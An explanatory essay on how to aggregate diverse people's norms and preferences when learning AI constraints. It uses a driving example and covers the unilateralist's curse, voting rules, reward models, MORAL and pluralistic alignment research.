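Banning something takes the option away from people who see nothing wrong with it, which is a reason to require broad agreement first. Some people avoid driving on Saturdays for religious reasons but do not usually want to stop others from driving, so an estimator that turned one person's abstention into a rule for everyone would misrepresent them. The loosest norm does not hold anyone to another person's scruples. It also never rules out a journey that somebody has made, whereas forbidding everything that anyone avoids can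 leave no permitted route.

This argument works best when the people who take the option also bear the consequences. Drivers who pass a school at speed 8 have shown that they accept the risk, but the children who also bear it are not among the demonstrators.

When the possible harm is grave or falls on others, one serious objection may be enough. Suppose a lone objector has only a one in a hundred chance of being right about the school street, but if they are right, driving on it would do a thousand times as much harm as the detour. The expected harm of leaving the street open is then ten times the harm of the detour. The objector may also know something the other drivers do not, such as where the children cross.

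These arguments are compatible if the quota depends on what is at stake. A town could set a low quota for bans that protect other people from serious harm and a high one for other bans. An analyst who applies a single estimator to a pooled dataset cannot set different quotas for different bans. Recordings of trips also do not show which behaviours put others in danger unless something goes wrong.

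### One careless driver, one scrupulous driver

Both extremes let one person determine the result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any member can act alone. Even if everyone means well and overestimates the value of acting as often as they underestimate it, the group acts too often, because the member with the most optimistic estimate decides whether it acts. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

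In their model, an action has a true value, and each person's estimate is that value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about half in a group of four and over 99 per cent in a group of 30.

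Hard likelihood has the same structure. Suppose speed 8 is too fast for a certain road, but one driver in a thousand misjudges it and drives at 8. A dataset of 1,000 drivers has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such driver, whose trip removes the protection for everybody.

Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". Their examples include the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and the giantess in Norse myth who kept the god Baldr in the underworld by refusing to weep. If opening a road has a true value of +1, each of four people has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly objecting, so a rule that lets any one of them close the road will do so about half the time.

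A majority vote makes both errors much rarer. With five people and a true value of −1, at least one person wrongly favours the action 58 per cent of the time, but a majority does so only 3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also consider people who cannot communicate and should therefore act only if their own estimate exceeds a higher threshold. In their example, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Similarly, an analyst could require more evidence to lift a ban as the number of recorded drivers grows.

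The model assumes that the action has one true value and that people who disagree about it have made errors. This assumption fits a dispute about whether a car can safely take a bend at 8. It fits less well if two drivers agree about the risk but disagree about how much is acceptable. A majority vote would settle that dispute without showing that either driver was mistaken.

Lone dissenters have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. They concede that universal conformity might not have improved history, a point that a forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up. A driver who enters an empty bus lane to let an ambulance pass may likewise show that the usual rule is too strict. Majority rule would leave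 that trip out of the inferred constraint, while hard likelihood would count it but give a drunk driver's trip the same weight.

### How driving differs from voting

Most pooled estimators count trips rather than people. Suppose nine cautious residents record ten trips each, and one fast taxi driver records 60. The taxi driver then makes 40 per cent of the trips. That is enough for likelihood with a 5 per cent error rate to return a cap of 8, although nine of the ten people have a cap of 5. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) mention a safeguard for online votes, that nobody should gain by taking part several times under different accounts. Here the taxi driver gains extra influence under a single account by recording more trips.

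If the records identify the drivers, the analyst can weight the trips so that each driver's trips add up to one vote. The taxi driver's share then falls to 10 per cent, and the cap to 5. Reweighting does not help with a hard likelihood, because a single trip decides the result at any positive weight.

Equal weights may not be right either. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that more experienced evaluators might count for more, or that people who influence one another should not count as fully independent. For example, a thousand taxi drivers who follow one dispatcher's instructions may be closer to one voter than to a thousand.

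Trips also differ from votes in that they can clearly show only what a person permits, since people avoid roads for many reasons besides a norm. If the three neighbours each use only the road nearest their own house but don't object to the other roads, majority rule closes three roads that nobody wanted to close. An analyst can reduce this problem by counting people as abstaining on a road unless they had both the chance and a good reason to use it. Exclusion makes roughly this correction if the analyst knows what the drivers wanted.

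People's behavior can also differ from the rules they endorse. A driver may speed and still support a lower limit with strict enforcement, while another may obey a limit they consider absurd because they fear a fine. Even a sincere personal norm is about what someone may do themselves, whereas a shared constraint applies to everyone. People who believe they should not drive on Saturdays may still think others should be allowed to.

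The demonstrators can also be an unrepresentative electorate. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take an action may exclude people who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Recordings of motorcyclists, for example, contain no trips by people who consider motorcycles too dangerous to ride, and they leave out the pedestrians whom the motorcyclists pass. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone affected, but reweighting the recorded trips cannot do this.

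### Asking people directly

A survey could avoid many of these problems. Each person would have one vote, could support a ban as well as oppose it, and could answer about everyone's conduct rather than their own. Pedestrians could take part. But people would have to state rules that are hard to put into words, which is why engineers use recordings.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at formulating it. An analyst could therefore show people recorded trips, ask whether cars in general should be allowed to drive like that, and count the answers as votes.

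Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which one comparison from each person was not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one split into strongly opposed halves. Two comparisons per person were enough under mild conditions. Similarly, two trips per driver can separate explanations that single trips cannot.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew a language model's written principles from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

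Consulting many people on every question is expensive, so some researchers use AI agents to represent different human perspectives. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 participants tried a simplified version of such a process and preferred it to one that used a single AI. The paper recommends using the agents to extend human participation, not to replace it. The same caution would apply to driving, because an agent that learned a person's views from their trips would again be assuming that the person endorses how they drive.

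### Pooled preferences follow a different rule

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses and choose the better one, and a *reward model* learns a score u for each response that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the model, such as who made each comparison. They prove that with unlimited data and a separate score for every option, the model ranks options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options.

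Suppose 60 per cent of people are cautious and 40 per cent are fast, and they compare three trips:

| Trip | Cautious people's ranking | Fast people's ranking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 5 | first | third | 0.6 |
| Speed 8, smooth braking | second | first | 0.7 |
| Speed 8, harsh braking | third | second | 0.2 |

With only the first two trips to choose from, speed 5 would win by 60 to 40. Adding a harsh version of the fast trip puts the smooth version ahead, because everybody prefers it to the harsh one.

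Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-duplicates of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. They also point out that developers often reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. The model then follows *Copeland's rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Speed 5 wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

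In a Borda count, a single fast driver among 1,000 people changes each share by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas one trip by that driver can change a hard constraint for everybody. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can also count against an option. But a ranking doesn't prohibit anything, so a planner that adds other rewards to the learned score may still choose the option that people ranked last.

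Borda counts, like quotas, don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant may not find out how they could afford college.

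Raters who understand the system also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which a developer averages ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, this evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they wanted. Using the median instead would remove this incentive. Dietrich and List prove that ordinary quota rules are also safe from such misreporting, but an estimator that counts trips is not, since a driver can make more trips.

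Both kinds of pooling can overrule a unanimous group if the family of possible answers is too narrow. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a restricted reward model can score one response above another that everyone prefers. Similarly, the pooled constraint allows the six-minute route that Ann and Ben both reject.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. A developer can then judge a response by the bottom of its range, which comes close to giving a small minority a veto. They tried this on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The best cautious version did so on 13 per cent, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared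 with 68 for the ordinary model. A near-veto has little downside in this setting because a chatbot that rejects one response can usually give another, whereas the three neighbours have only three roads to choose from.

### Learning the norms separately and weighing them later

Developers who pool data use an aggregation rule even if they never chose one. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, drawing on *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three standard voting methods each put a different option first.

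An analyst can make the choice explicit by learning each norm separately and combining the results afterwards. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) does this with rewards, learning one reward function per expert from demonstrations labelled by expert. A person then picks the better trajectory from pairs the agent has produced, and the method uses these choices to weight each expert's reward. The agent maximises the weighted sum.

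Peschl and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where an agent could deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles. One expert helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided stepping on vases. With 25 questions in each run, the method produced agents that closely matched a wide range of priorities among the three tasks.

They then simulated a hostile judge who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both experts' rewards discouraged breaking them and the judge could only adjust the weights. A prohibition that all the experts share can therefore hold even when the weights are bad, but only if every reward in the sum encourages safe behaviour. The main test also included a delivery reward that ignored the vases, and agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases.

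A prohibition that only one expert respects has no such protection, and the method leaves its weight to whoever answers the questions. The way the weights work also matters. Peschl and colleagues prove that, with the weights fixed, the agent's behaviour π minimises

w₁ D(π ‖ p₁) + … + w_k D(π ‖ p_k)

where pᵢ is the distribution of trajectories in the model of expert i, and wᵢ is that expert's weight. Their learned rewards give every trajectory some probability, so each term can stay finite and the result is a compromise.

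Hard constraints would behave very differently in this formula. If one expert's norm forbids a trajectory, pᵢ is zero for that trajectory, and any behaviour that includes it gets an infinite penalty, however small that expert's weight. With one cautious and one fast driver, the agent would use only speeds 1 to 5. With three neighbours whose norms each allow a different road, every choice would have an infinite penalty. So the same hard norms give the loosest result if the analyst pools the trips first, and the strictest if the analyst combines separate models with this formula.

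Another possibility is to leave the norms separate and have each car follow its own passenger's norm. Conitzer and colleagues compare this approach to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. It works well for choosing between the scenic route and the quick one, but it does not help the residents near the school, who object to what other people's cars do. They also warn that separate AI systems with different goals may come into conflict, as cars with caps of 5 and 8 might on a narrow road.

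### Pluralism about prohibitions and harm

Research on *pluralistic alignment* aims to build AI systems that reflect a range of human values instead of one average. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes three versions, in which a system presents several reasonable answers, lets users steer it towards a particular perspective, or matches the distribution of views in a population. These approaches suit a chatbot better than a car, which has to take one route at one speed. A car that matched a population of fast and slow drivers would drive fast on some trips and slowly on others, which is neither group's norm.

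*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that varied outputs are not enough and that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate. A pooled cap of 8 hides such a conflict. An analyst who knows the groups could instead report speeds 6 to 8 as contested, along with the share of people on each side, and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

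In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings differed most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the scale. The choice of quota matters most for these prompts, because when people agree, any quota gives the same result.

Prompts about immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, tended to receive higher ratings than prompts about psychological or social harm. These ratings give a developer who wants a low quota for grave harms some evidence about which harms people consider grave, but not about how many objections should be enough.

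Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2 per cent. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain, but the result is still a reason not to use age or politics as a stand-in for a person's norm. Models adapted to individual raters predicted their judgments better than unadapted models.

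In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of combining safety judgments. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per response. The raters disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, so the result of a majority vote can depend on whom the researchers recruit.

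Ali and colleagues then trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings. One version kept every rating, and the others used the majority's rating, only unanimous ratings, the first rater's rating or the average. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. A majority vote erases the objection of a single rater among three, so the result suggests that minority objections contain useful information about harm. However, keeping every rating may also have given the models more training examples, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for only 1,761 responses, and this could also explain the difference.
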